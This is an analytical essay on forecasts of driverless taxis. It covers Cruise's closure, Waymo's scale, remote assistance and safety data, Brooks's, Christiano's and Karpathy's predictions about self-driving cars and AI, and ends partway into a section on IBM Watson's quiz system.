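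Tesla's promise of a million cars was somewhat less absurd than the ratio suggests. Elon Musk, its chief executive, expected a software update to turn cars that customers already owned into taxis, which could have put a million in service almost overnight. That software didn't arrive. In October 2026 Tesla was still saying that customers' cars might drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, and only in zones where its taxis already operate, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*. Tesla has also told owners of an older generation of cars that their hardware can't support unsupervised driving.

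A company's promise is also weak evidence about timing because a firm that needs investors, engineers and the goodwill of city governments has good reasons to announce an early date whether or not its engineers believe it. If it would announce "two years" in either case, the likelihood ratio of the announcement is close to 1. Spending is better evidence because a firm loses money if it is wrong, although GM and Ford spent billions of dollars on a technology that neither brought into wide use.

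### How Cruise closed

Cruise is the clearest case of a company reaching a milestone and then losing it. In June 2022 California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi-like services, let Cruise charge for driverless rides in San Francisco with up to 30 cars, at night and at no more than 30 miles per hour. In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to run paid driverless services across the city at all hours.

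On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over to clear the road, dragging the woman about 20 feet underneath it. Three weeks later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. The DMV said Cruise had not at first shown it video of the dragging, which Cruise disputed. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations everywhere, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding it after spending more than $10 billion.

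Waymo went on carrying passengers on the same streets under the same regulators, so Cruise's closure is not evidence that driverless taxis did not work in 2023. The pulling-over manoeuvre was a software error, the company's dealings with the DMV were a management failure, and GM explained the closure by the time and money that a large service would take in an increasingly competitive market. However, the case exposes a gap in many resolution criteria. The correct answer to a question asking whether Cruise would offer paid driverless rides by the end of 2022 was "yes", but two years later the company had no service. Requiring a service to last, say, twelve months would have dealt with this.

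### The services in late 2026

Waymo is by far the largest American operator. In late October 2026 it was running in 15 US metropolitan areas and completing more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo to add nearly 250 square miles to robotaxi service areas*. In May 2024 it was completing about 50,000 a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. The company does not publish the size of its fleet in each city. Bloomberg estimated in September that it had more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, as cited in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026). The estimates for all cities add up to at least 3,600 cars. This is consistent with the June recall of nearly 3,900 cars, presumably most or all of the fleet, reported in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis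 from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

Operators in California must report their trips to the state, which provides a check on the company's figures. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds 1,528,823 Waymo rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, which is roughly 70% of Waymo's rides. The September figure was 50% higher than in September 2025, but only about 8% above the previous weekly peak, in April. Cars drove 47.9% of their miles with no rider on board, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. The state's air regulator had estimated 38.5% for human-driven ride-hailing in 2018, so Waymo's cars are not yet obviously more efficient at finding their next passenger. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was moving cars into new territory.

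Amazon's Zoox builds a car with no steering wheel or pedals, so it needed an exemption from federal safety standards before it could charge for rides. It got one at the end of July, with a limit of 2,500 cars a year (Popa, 2026, *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*), and began taking fares on 10 August. By late November it had carried more than a million riders in San Francisco and Las Vegas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026), though most of them presumably rode free. The Los Angeles County launch was for employees and their friends and families, so it belongs with the trials for selected riders in the first table.

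Tetlock's original example, driverless Uber cars, was also set in Las Vegas. Cadena 3's *Zoox de Amazon amplía su servicio de robotaxis al aeropuerto* reports that Nevada has now issued commercial robotaxi permits to Uber, Tesla and Waymo. Uber plans to use cars from Zoox and from Motional, which nuTonomy eventually became part of. Whether the milestone had been reached by September 2026 depends on whether "Uber" in Tetlock's example meant the company or any taxi ordered by phone.

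Tesla's figures need the most care. The Teslarati article *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) reports 1,507 Tesla vehicles on the Texas register of automated vehicles on 17 November, against 1,321 for Waymo. Registered cars are permitted to operate but do not necessarily carry passengers. Bloomberg's estimates for Waymo's four Texas cities add up to about 500 cars, well under half the number Waymo had registered two months later. Mileage is a better guide. Tesla's taxis had driven nearly 2 million miles without supervision by the end of September, a distance Waymo covers in about four days. In December Tesla claimed 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, points out that the company did not clarify whether this includes supervised driving. Tesla's cars in the Bay Area still carry safety drivers.

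Waymo's 500,000 trips a week are roughly 0.8% to 0.9% of American ride-hailing, and the other driverless companies add very little. This share is an estimate because nobody publishes the total number of trips. Lyft reported 828 million rides in 2024, nearly all of them in the United States. If that was between 24% and 30% of the market, as estimates based on card spending suggest, Americans took 2.8 to 3.5 billion trips that year, or 53 to 66 million a week. In San Francisco, where driverless taxis are common, the research firm YipitData put Waymo at about a quarter of ride-hailing spending within its service area as early as spring 2025. Waymo's 200 million miles a year are about one in every 16,000 miles that Americans drive.

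Recent growth rates support very different forecasts. Waymo's rides grew tenfold in about two years to early 2026. If that rate continued and total demand stayed the same, driverless cars would provide half of US ride-hailing trips in three to four years. At the 50% annual growth that California recorded in September, it would take about ten years. Growth can also stop for reasons unrelated to demand. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from all California freeways after three of its cars entered a closed construction zone and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every state. It had previously paused freeway rides in May over construction zones and resumed them in late July.

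### Remote assistance and the power cut of December 2025

How much remote assistance a driverless taxi needs affects both what the milestone means and how much labour the service saves. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how this assistance works, using the example of a construction site with unusually arranged cones.

When the car can't interpret a situation with enough confidence, such as which lane a set of cones is meant to close, it sends a question to a human agent. The agent sees live video from the car's cameras and a three-dimensional model of what its sensors have detected, and can rewind the video to see how the scene developed. The agent usually just answers the question, for example by saying that the left lane is closed, but in harder cases can tell the car to use a particular lane or draw a path for it to consider. The software treats the reply as one more input and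 may reject it. The car keeps processing sensor data while it waits, and often the problem resolves itself before anyone replies. If the car still can't proceed, it stops, and as a last resort a roadside crew drives it away.

This arrangement needs few people as long as the cars run into trouble at different times. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43. During the power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many cars needed help at once.

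That day a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of the city, and traffic signals went dark along major streets. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as the law expects human drivers to do, but the cars sometimes also sent staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and that they had worked in smaller outages. For the first few hours there was no serious problem. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above the usual level, and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections for an answer, and traffic built up behind them. Within an hour Waymo had suspended the service.

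A queue like this can form abruptly. In an invented example, 20 agents can each answer 120 requests an hour, or 2,400 in total. They keep up with 2,300 requests an hour, but at 3,000 the backlog grows by 600 an hour. A new request then has to wait 15 minutes after the first hour and half an hour after the second. A 30% rise in requests has increased the wait from seconds to long enough for a car to block a street. The waiting cars also make traffic worse, which may generate more requests.

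Waymo's cars crossed intersections with dark signals more than 7,000 times that day, so they had the basic driving skill. But *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The account of the hearing from SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, gives the figure as "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, which is probably wrong, since one car can stop several times. According to the same account, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters heading to two fires. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* mentions one wait of 53 minutes. Stanford CIS, a research centre on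 law and technology, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, a difficult problem for a system that treats each car separately.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they need fewer confirmations, which should fix this particular failure. The more general weakness is that thousands of cars run the same software, so if one car handles an event badly, many others probably will at the same time. Human drivers also cope badly with power cuts, but Waymo's cars all depended on the same 70 people for confirmations.

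Critics also question whether such cars are really driverless. Waymo says the car is always "in charge" of driving. Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who specialises in the safety of these vehicles, replies in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that being in charge of a task is not the same as performing all of it. If a remote agent draws a path and the car follows it, a person has arguably made a driving decision. Waymo answers that its staff do not monitor cars continuously, cannot steer them and respond only when a car sends a request. The dispute does not affect resolution criteria based on whether a driver was on board, but it would matter a great deal for criteria based on whether software can do the whole job.

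The most useful fact here would be how often remote staff intervene. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven companies for this figure in early 2026, and none would give it. A partial count is now available from California's data. Hubbard reports 161,824 stops with remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, which is about four for every 100 rides, or one every 206 miles. This may leave out questions that staff answer while the car keeps moving. By comparison, the New York Times reported in 2023 that Cruise's staff had been intervening every 2.5 to 5 miles. The measures differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Waymo's cars need much less help than Cruise's did. However, Waymo's rate per mile was the same in the second and third quarters of 2026, so its need for help was no longer visibly shrinking.

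Remote staff don't cancel the labour savings. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes about 300 full-time employees. If a human driver completes two rides an hour for 40 hours a week, the 400,000 weekly rides that Waymo provided in February would have taken 5,000 full-time drivers, or about 17 for every remote agent. The productivity estimate discussed earlier allows one new worker for every five drivers, so this leaves considerable room for the technicians, cleaners and roadside crews that Waymo also employs.

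### The safety evidence

Waymo compares its crashes with an estimate of what human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%, or about 180 crashes in total instead of roughly 1,020. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. The difference was especially large at intersections, where its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles and human drivers would have had about 404.

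These are the company's own comparisons, but an earlier version went through peer review. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues (2025), mostly Waymo employees, compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with police-reported crashes by human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. They adjusted the human figures for the streets where Waymo drives. They found 85% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, but because such crashes are rare, the confidence interval ran from roughly 40% to 99%.

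Insurance claims are somewhat easier to compare than crash reports, since a claim costs money whoever files it. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, used them in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's liability claims were 88% lower for property damage and 92% lower for injuries than those of human drivers in the same areas. This comparison slightly favors Waymo, because many people drive old cars without modern safety equipment. Compared with human drivers of recent models only, Waymo's claims were still 86% and 90% lower.

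Waymo employees took part in both studies, and the company supplies its own mileage. However, US regulators publish the crash reports that operators must file, so Waymo could not easily hide a large number of injuries. The crash reports also agree with insurance claims, which is reassuring. It seems very likely that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the streets where they operate. That conclusion doesn't extend to Tesla or Zoox, which have driven far fewer miles, or to freeways, where the DMV considered Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" even though the construction-zone incidents had hurt nobody. An average crash rate is also a poor guide to rare situations that could one day kill several people at once, such as a car driving into a crew of road workers.

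There is much less evidence on deaths. At the American average of about one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had roughly 2.7 deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles. At least two fatal crashes had involved Waymo cars by the end of 2025. In San Francisco, a speeding driver ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo before another car struck him. Waymo's car does not seem to have caused either death, but the human average counts deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include both.

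Suppose those were the only two deaths over the full distance. The 95% confidence interval for the death rate would then run from about 0.1 to 2.7 per 100 million miles, so the rate for Waymo's cars could be anywhere from a tenth of the average driver's to more than twice it. If there were no further deaths, the fleet would need to drive about 630 million miles in total before one could conclude with 95% confidence that its death rate was below the human rate. At 50 million miles a quarter, it would reach that distance in the spring of 2028.

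That assumes an unusually good record. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that if a fleet's death rate were similar to that of human drivers, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Waymo would take more than 40 years to drive that far at its current pace, or about four years with a fleet ten times as large.

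## Two forecasters who scored themselves: Rodney Brooks and Paul Christiano

Rodney Brooks and Paul Christiano, neither of whom was selling a taxi service, publicly reviewed their own forecasts, while most of the companies that promised driverless taxis never explained why they missed their dates. Brooks, who once ran MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored it every January since. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, began betting in early 2016 that self-driving ride-hailing would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He lost and wrote a detailed account of why.

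Brooks had a reputation as a pessimist, and Christiano was more optimistic than nearly everyone he talked to. By 2018, though, their views about cars were compatible. Brooks said driverless taxis would not reach ten major cities before 2025, and Christiano thought they would probably miss his own deadline of July 2023. They differ much more on what we can infer about the rest of AI from driverless cars.

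### Brooks's list and its labels

Brooks (2018) used three labels in *My Dated Predictions*. "NET 2025" means no earlier than 2025, so the prediction fails if the event happens before that year begins. "BY 2031" means the event will have happened by that year. "NIML", for "not in my lifetime", means not before 2050, when he will have just turned 95. A few predictions have both a NET and a BY date, which together make a window.

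Brooks's main reason for expecting delay was that people underestimate how long adoption takes after a successful demonstration. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich had a van drive itself for 20 kilometres on a public freeway at 90 kilometres per hour, and thirty years later nobody could hail such a vehicle. Brooks also gave an example from outside AI, the internet addressing system IPv6, which engineers had defined by 1996 because the old system was going to run out of addresses. No technical obstacle prevented the switch, yet at the end of 2017 IPv6 carried between 2% and 20% of traffic, depending on the category. Brooks admitted that his own method would have predicted universal adoption by about 2010.

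In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that his predictions held up pretty well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic. The table compares six of them with the record. The verdicts come from that scorecard, except those on freeway lanes (dated January 2022) and on banning human drivers (dated July 2026).

| Prediction | Date | Brooks's verdict | Check against the record |
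|---|---|---|---|
| A public freeway has a lane only for cars in truly driverless mode | NET 2021 | Right about the date, but too optimistic | Right, though nobody was building one |
| First driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours | NET 2022 | Had not happened even in 2023, because people were helping Cruise's cars | Right if San Francisco was first (2022), wrong if the Phoenix suburbs count (October 2020) |
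| Such services in 10 major US cities, with cars that people drive at other times | NET 2025 | The dual use is unlikely before 2050 | Right; Waymo was in three metropolitan areas when 2025 began |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Unlikely to happen sooner | Probably right, but still open |
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points | NET 2032 | Waymo's San Francisco service looks like this, but has humans in the loop | Too pessimistic by over seven years, unless remote help or imprecise drop-offs disqualify Waymo |
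| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | NET 2027, BY 2031 | First date safe, second in grave danger | First date almost certainly right, second open |

Whether Brooks was right about the first driverless taxi service depends largely on what counts as a major city. Waymo's service in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, opened to the general public in October 2020. Brooks (2020), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, had already argued that Chandler is not what most Americans would call a major city, although it is the country's 84th largest, and that seems fair. The prediction is dated NET (no earlier than) 2022 in the original post and in every scorecard up to Brooks (2021), *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*. From Brooks (2022), *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, onward, the date is NET 2021, although he says he has never changed that column. An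 earlier date makes this kind of prediction safer, because it rules out less. The change was probably a copying error, since another prediction in the same table is dated NET 2021, and it doesn't affect the verdict because no service opened in a major US city during 2021.

The result of the prediction about 50 cities could depend on whether cities or metropolitan areas are counted. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, marked it correct in July, eighteen months early. He expected Waymo to double from five cities to ten in 2026 and didn't think it could then grow fivefold in 2027. By October, Waymo was already in 15 metropolitan areas. More importantly, the prediction is about cities, and one metropolitan area can contain several of the 100 biggest. The Phoenix service alone covers at least parts of Phoenix, Mesa, Chandler and Scottsdale. Counted by city, Waymo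 is closer to 50 than Brooks assumed, although it still probably won't get there by the end of 2027.

The labels are a more serious weakness. Of the 18 predictions in his self-driving table, 17 have only a NET date or the label NIML, so only unexpectedly fast progress could prove them wrong. Brooks also holds that no truly driverless taxi service exists yet. By that standard, someone who in 2018 had answered "not before 2050" to all 18 would have made no mistakes so far. So we can't tell from his record whether he understood the technology or was just sceptical about everything. Brooks came close to conceding this when he asked whether he deserved credit for saying that dedicated lanes and self-parking garages would take a while, given that nobody was working on them. He now expects to miss the only BY date in the table, which is for a city that bans human drivers.

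His AI table contains bolder predictions, and he scored one of them leniently. He predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. In January 2022 he wrote that the candidates, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models, all seemed to be derivatives of deep learning. If that was all he got, he added, he would probably have to give himself a bad grade. After language models took off in 2023, Brooks counted them as a correct prediction, although he describes them in the same scorecard as built on deep networks.

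### Does remote help disqualify a driverless taxi?

In January 2025 Brooks added a new category, "hemming and hawing", for cases where something appears to have happened much sooner than he expected, but the companies did not deliver what they had promised. He uses it mostly for services that seem to run without people but rely on undisclosed human help. The most important case is Waymo in San Francisco, which he says looks and feels like a service he had not expected until 2032.

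Critics say that this category protects him from a clear miss. The self-driving entries in his 2018 list don't mention remote help. In an online discussion of *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), one reader complained that his standard was so broad and ambiguous that probably nothing Waymo did would meet it. Another recommended that anyone who wants a credible scorecard use a third-party platform such as Metaculus, a forecasting site where forecasters don't judge whether their own predictions came true.

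The charge is only partly fair, because Brooks set the condition before Waymo succeeded. In a comment dated 1 January 2019, which he reprinted a year later, he wrote that a driverless service must have no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". At that point no company had opened a driverless service to the public. When Waymo did so in Chandler, Brooks refused to count it because the cars had remote overseers. He pointed out that Waymo would not say whether one overseer handled more than one car, and in 2021 that was a good question to raise.

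However, the condition has since become stricter and the facts have changed. Waymo says its staff answer requests for guidance from the cars, which is different from operating them remotely. With one agent for every 43 cars, the company has clearly not just moved each driver to an office. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that remote help is believed to come every few miles. That fits the 2023 reports about Cruise, but it is far more often than California's figures suggest for Waymo.

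Brooks also applies the condition unevenly. In July 2026 he decided that services with remote help would count towards the prediction about 50 cities, since the world had "changed out from under" him. He expected to be right about that prediction even with those services counted. Under the same rule, his prediction for 2032 would have been wrong by seven and a half years, since anyone could hail a Waymo in San Francisco from June 2024. Yet in the same post he wants to claim accuracy for predictions about things that didn't happen the way everyone had said they would.

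He has two better defences, both in the 2018 text. First, the prediction requires arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, and his comment beside it compares this with what Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis already offered. He took two dozen Waymo rides in 2025 and complains that the car rarely dropped him right at his house. In August 2026, he described in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* another ride that ended somewhere else, even after more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support. The experience of one rider on a steep San Francisco street may not be typical, but it is relevant to the prediction's wording. Second, Brooks said that his milestones were about viable, sustainable businesses and not demonstrations, and Waymo has not shown that it makes money. An independent judge would probably mark the prediction too pessimistic about the driving and leave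 the business part open.

Outside judges make mistakes too. The Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (January 2024), which discussed Brooks's predictions, described sceptics as "ultimately validated" because authorities had ordered driverless taxis off the streets. The order applied only to Cruise, not to Waymo.

Brooks predicts that from 2026 to 2035, Waymo and Zoox will determine whether driverless taxis succeed in the United States, and that the key metric will be how often humans have to intervene, because that will determine profitability. The second prediction looks doubtful, because Waymo already needs far less labour for remote support than it would for drivers. The price of the cars and the miles they drive empty could easily matter more.

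### Christiano's bets

Christiano attached probabilities to his forecast, so a reader can tell how wrong he was. In April 2016 he gave a 60% chance that ten cities would have the service by July 2023. His estimate was 50% to 60% by mid-2017 and below 50% by 2018. He had spent ten to twenty hours learning about the field and an hour or two on the forecast. When he offered to bet at even odds, so many people disagreed with him that he made about a dozen such bets.

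At a 60% chance of winning, an even bet of $100 has an expected profit of $20, which is a thin margin for someone with so little information. Christiano says he wanted to stake out a position rather than make money. His general principle was that seven years is a long time and that people are too confident when they extrapolate from current limitations. The dozen bets amount to roughly one test of this principle, because they all depended on nearly the same event.

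The result was not close by the deadline. Christiano thought the 2022 service in Phoenix was the first that might meet the terms. Cruise had waiting lists in several other places, but Brooks reports that it had begun operating in only six cities when it shut down later in 2023. In hindsight, Christiano thought 30% to 40% would have been a better forecast in 2016, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%.

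This is hard to verify from one outcome, but later events give it some support. Driverless taxis probably reached ten large cities during 2026, about three years after his deadline. An event that took ten years seems to have had more than a negligible chance of taking seven. Christiano mentions the pandemic, which set back ride-hailing generally, as one of the accidents that affected the timing. Brooks refuses to accept that excuse from optimistic forecasters, because his predictions are about how much unexpected events delay things, and Covid was another such event. Brooks is right about how to score a forecast, since the 40% chance Christiano gave to failure had to include all such accidents. But if the pandemic contributed to the delay, the delay is weaker evidence about how hard the technology was.

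The two men also disagree about whether there was a bubble of optimism. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions that car and technology executives had made by 2017. By his count, 18 had fallen due by the end of 2025 and none had come true. Christiano remembers widespread doubt. Most of the people he talked to thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars said it seemed crazy. Both accounts can be true, because executives spoke to investors in public while Christiano heard private opinions from people who were deciding whether to bet against him. The engineers he talked to were right about the deadline, so whether driverless cars are an example of experts being too optimistic depends on which experts are meant.

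In July 2023 another reader asked Christiano whether he would bet again, with a deadline of July 2028, and he said yes. His median was about two and a half years until a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities, or roughly the end of January 2026. He had raised the figure from two years within a minute of posting it, and cited the change to indicate how stable the forecast was.

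Driverless services had not reached the milestone by that date. At the start of January 2026, Waymo was operating in five metropolitan areas and Zoox was giving free rides in Las Vegas. Counting cities instead of areas adds San Jose and perhaps Mesa, for a total of only seven or eight of the 50 largest. By late 2026 the count had probably reached ten, with Los Angeles, Phoenix, San Francisco, San Jose, Atlanta, Las Vegas and Waymo's four Texas cities. The milestone therefore came some months after his median, unless restrictions on new riders disqualify some of these cities. A median should be too early half the time, and missing by months is a good result for someone who said he knew only the companies' public announcements.

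Some of the original bets set a harder condition, requiring the service to cover more than half of the commutes in each city. His median for that version was three and a half years, or about January 2027. The service looks unlikely to reach that coverage by then, since Waymo's Texas fleets are still small.

### From driverless cars to transformative AI

Christiano used the lost bets to reconsider a much larger forecast. In July 2023 he gave about a 30% chance that transformative AI would arrive by July 2033. He defined transformative AI as systems with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. This is close to the probability he wished he had given for cars in 2016, so one worry is that he was repeating his mistake.

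His reply begins by arguing that driving, which requires perceiving the world and reacting to it quickly, may be no easier for a machine than engineering or science. Slow progress on cars would be strong evidence against rapid progress on harder tasks if, as people often assume, AI should master driving many years before it can do the work of a software engineer. His argument applies Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in the 1980s that it was easier to make computers match adults at board games and intelligence tests than match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. The usual explanation is that perception and movement were refined over hundreds of millions of years of evolution, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard only because we are not very good at it.

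Later events fit this argument quite well, since software started doing useful engineering while robots still struggled to pick things up. Some of the evidence comes from Brooks. He predicted in 2018 that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030, and he still considers the hands on today's robots pathetic compared with human hands. In the same scorecard, he acknowledges that AI coding assistants had improved rapidly over the previous year or so.

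The paradox has limits. Humans did not evolve to drive, and the paradox cannot be used to predict when machines will be able to do science. It only removes a reason to think that science must come much later than driving. By the same reasoning, if driving is a poor guide to the difficulty of expert work, the spread of driverless taxis in 2026 should not make anyone much more confident that AI will soon replace experts.

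Christiano's second argument is that driving depends unusually heavily on reliability. Most driving is easy, and the job is mainly to avoid a serious mistake in the rare moments when it isn't. Software engineers, by contrast, can write tests, think for an hour and fix what they got wrong. He therefore thought it was a mistake to conclude from cars that reliability would hold back AI everywhere.

Checking can greatly reduce errors. Suppose an AI system writes a correct piece of code 90% of the time, and tests catch nine out of ten of its errors. If it tries again whenever a test fails, about 1.1% of the code that finally passes will be wrong (0.01 / 0.91), compared with 10% without tests. A driverless car can't try again in this way, because it can't undo a collision. Further attempts also don't reduce the 1.1%, because the tests miss those errors. The argument is therefore strong for work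 that somebody can check easily and much weaker for work like designing a bridge or running a company, where a mistake may take years to appear.

Christiano also accepted that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" was much bigger than he had guessed from outside. He expected this to hold throughout machine learning, which counts against rapid progress. He had made similar mistakes in other areas before he had worked in the field for years. The experience made him trust sceptical forecasts only somewhat more.

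One missed deadline justified some change in his forecasts, but not a change from an even chance to a remote one. Suppose that in 2016 he had trusted his own 60% and a sceptic's 10% equally, which would have given a forecast of 35%. The failure to reach ten cities had a probability of 40% on his view and 90% on the sceptic's, so it was 2.25 times as likely if the sceptic was right. By Bayes' rule, this raises the sceptic's share of his trust from 50% to 69%. If the same two views later gave 60% and 10% on another question, his forecast would be about 25% instead of 35%.

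His last and least convincing argument is about other people's opinions. On cars, people in the field thought his forecast of 30% by July 2023 was too high. On transformative AI, the researchers he most respects thought 30% by July 2033 was too low. But a person who expects rapid progress is likely to respect researchers who expect it too. He addresses this partly by pointing to their track records over the previous ten years, but he still chose them himself. The wider machine-learning community was about as sceptical of his AI forecast as it had been of his forecast for cars. He has also spent thousands of hours on AI, compared with ten or twenty on cars. The extra work should help, unless it only elaborates a mistaken assumption.

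### Karpathy's case for slow AI agents

Andrej Karpathy drew a more pessimistic lesson from the same technology. He was a founding member of OpenAI and led the computer-vision team for Tesla's driver-assistance system until 2022. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he predicted that AI agents, systems that carry out long computer tasks by themselves, would take about a decade to become as useful as a good employee. He was reasoning from self-driving cars, where an impressive demonstration had come many years before a product.

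Karpathy explains the delay as a "march of nines". A system has one nine if it works 90% of the time, two at 99%, and three at 99.9%. In his experience, each new nine takes about as much work as the one before, although it removes far fewer failures. If each nine takes two years, a team whose demo works 90% of the time today will need eight more years to reach 99.999%. The nines matter for agents because errors accumulate over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to 90%.

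He added that self-driving was still nowhere near done. He said Waymo had very few cars because they were not economical, and that the empty driver's seat was a little deceptive when centres full of remote staff were helping. Waymo's fleet has grown since then, and its remote staff are too few to account for much of the service, but it may well still lose money, as he said.

Critics of this analogy reply that software doesn't need as many nines of reliability before it becomes useful. A car that drives itself 99% of the time still needs a driver in the seat for the whole trip, so a taxi company saves no wages. A coding assistant that does half of a programmer's work correctly can save hours, provided that checking the code takes less time than writing it. This seems to me the most important difference between the two cases, and it explains how AI could have large economic effects long before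 it is reliable. But the difference matters less under Christiano's definition of transformative AI, which requires systems that can stand in for experts. An agent working alone for weeks would still need to be highly reliable. Karpathy argues that some software must be as reliable as a self-driving car, because a single mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people.

A car also has to carry its own computer, which limits the size of the neural network that can drive it. A chip that draws 36 watts uses 0.36 kilowatt-hours over ten hours of driving, or less than 1% of a 55-kilowatt-hour battery. A chip that draws a hundred times as much power would use about 65% of the battery. Language models run in data centres and don't face this limit, so developers could make them much larger while car companies could not do the same. This is a good reason to expect the early nines of reliability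 to come faster for software. It is less clear that size helps with the last nines, which depend on rare situations that may hardly appear in the training data.

Patel objected that nobody has to build a fleet to deploy an AI agent, and that a company can run a second copy as soon as it has a spare computer. Brooks agrees that copying software costs nothing but says that software still typically takes 20 years or more to scale up, because businesses wait to see how others fare and dislike changing the way they work. His example is Linux, a free operating system from 1991 that Microsoft adopted only in 2012. He says that hardware takes even longer, and that a technology needs more than 50 years of deployment at scale to reshape the economy. When a reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, he replied that every generation mistakenly thinks "this time is different".

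Past cases support Brooks more often than not, but this is a rule of thumb drawn from examples he chose. Linux had to displace systems that already worked, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for help with a report does not have to replace anything first. Some growth has also been faster than Brooks expected. He did not foresee that the total number of launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would grow by 38% a year for eight years, from 46 to 582, even though rockets cannot be copied for free.

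Waymo spent more than a decade making its cars reliable enough to carry the public without a driver, and expanded slowly for five more years. It then tripled the number of metropolitan areas it served in about ten months. If AI agents follow the same pattern, Karpathy could be right that reliability will take a long time, but people who expect agents to spread slowly afterwards could be badly wrong.

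## IBM Watson in cancer clinics

By September 2017, more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use IBM's Watson for cancer patients, though nobody had yet shown that it chose treatments well. Waymo's cars, by contrast, could drive without anyone at the wheel for years before they served more than a few cities. Hospitals knew Watson's name from a 2011 television quiz, where its performance had impressed economists, but the cancer product produced its answers very differently from the quiz system.

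### How the quiz system worked

A *Jeopardy!* clue describes something without naming it, and contestants have a few seconds to supply the name. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) explains how IBM's software did this. The software first analysed the clue, looking especially for a word that showed the type of answer needed, such as a city or a film. It then ran many searches of a stored library of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works, and extracted several hundred candidate answers from the results. A quick filter reduced these to about a hundred.

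Next, the software gathered evidence for each candidate by searching again for passages that contained both the candidate and words from the clue. More than 50 programs scored this evidence in different ways. For the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", one retrieved passage was "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." A program that counted shared words gave Ford and Nixon nearly the same score, but a program that analysed grammar scored Nixon higher because he received the pardon. Other programs compared dates and places. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817, but not Cervantes.

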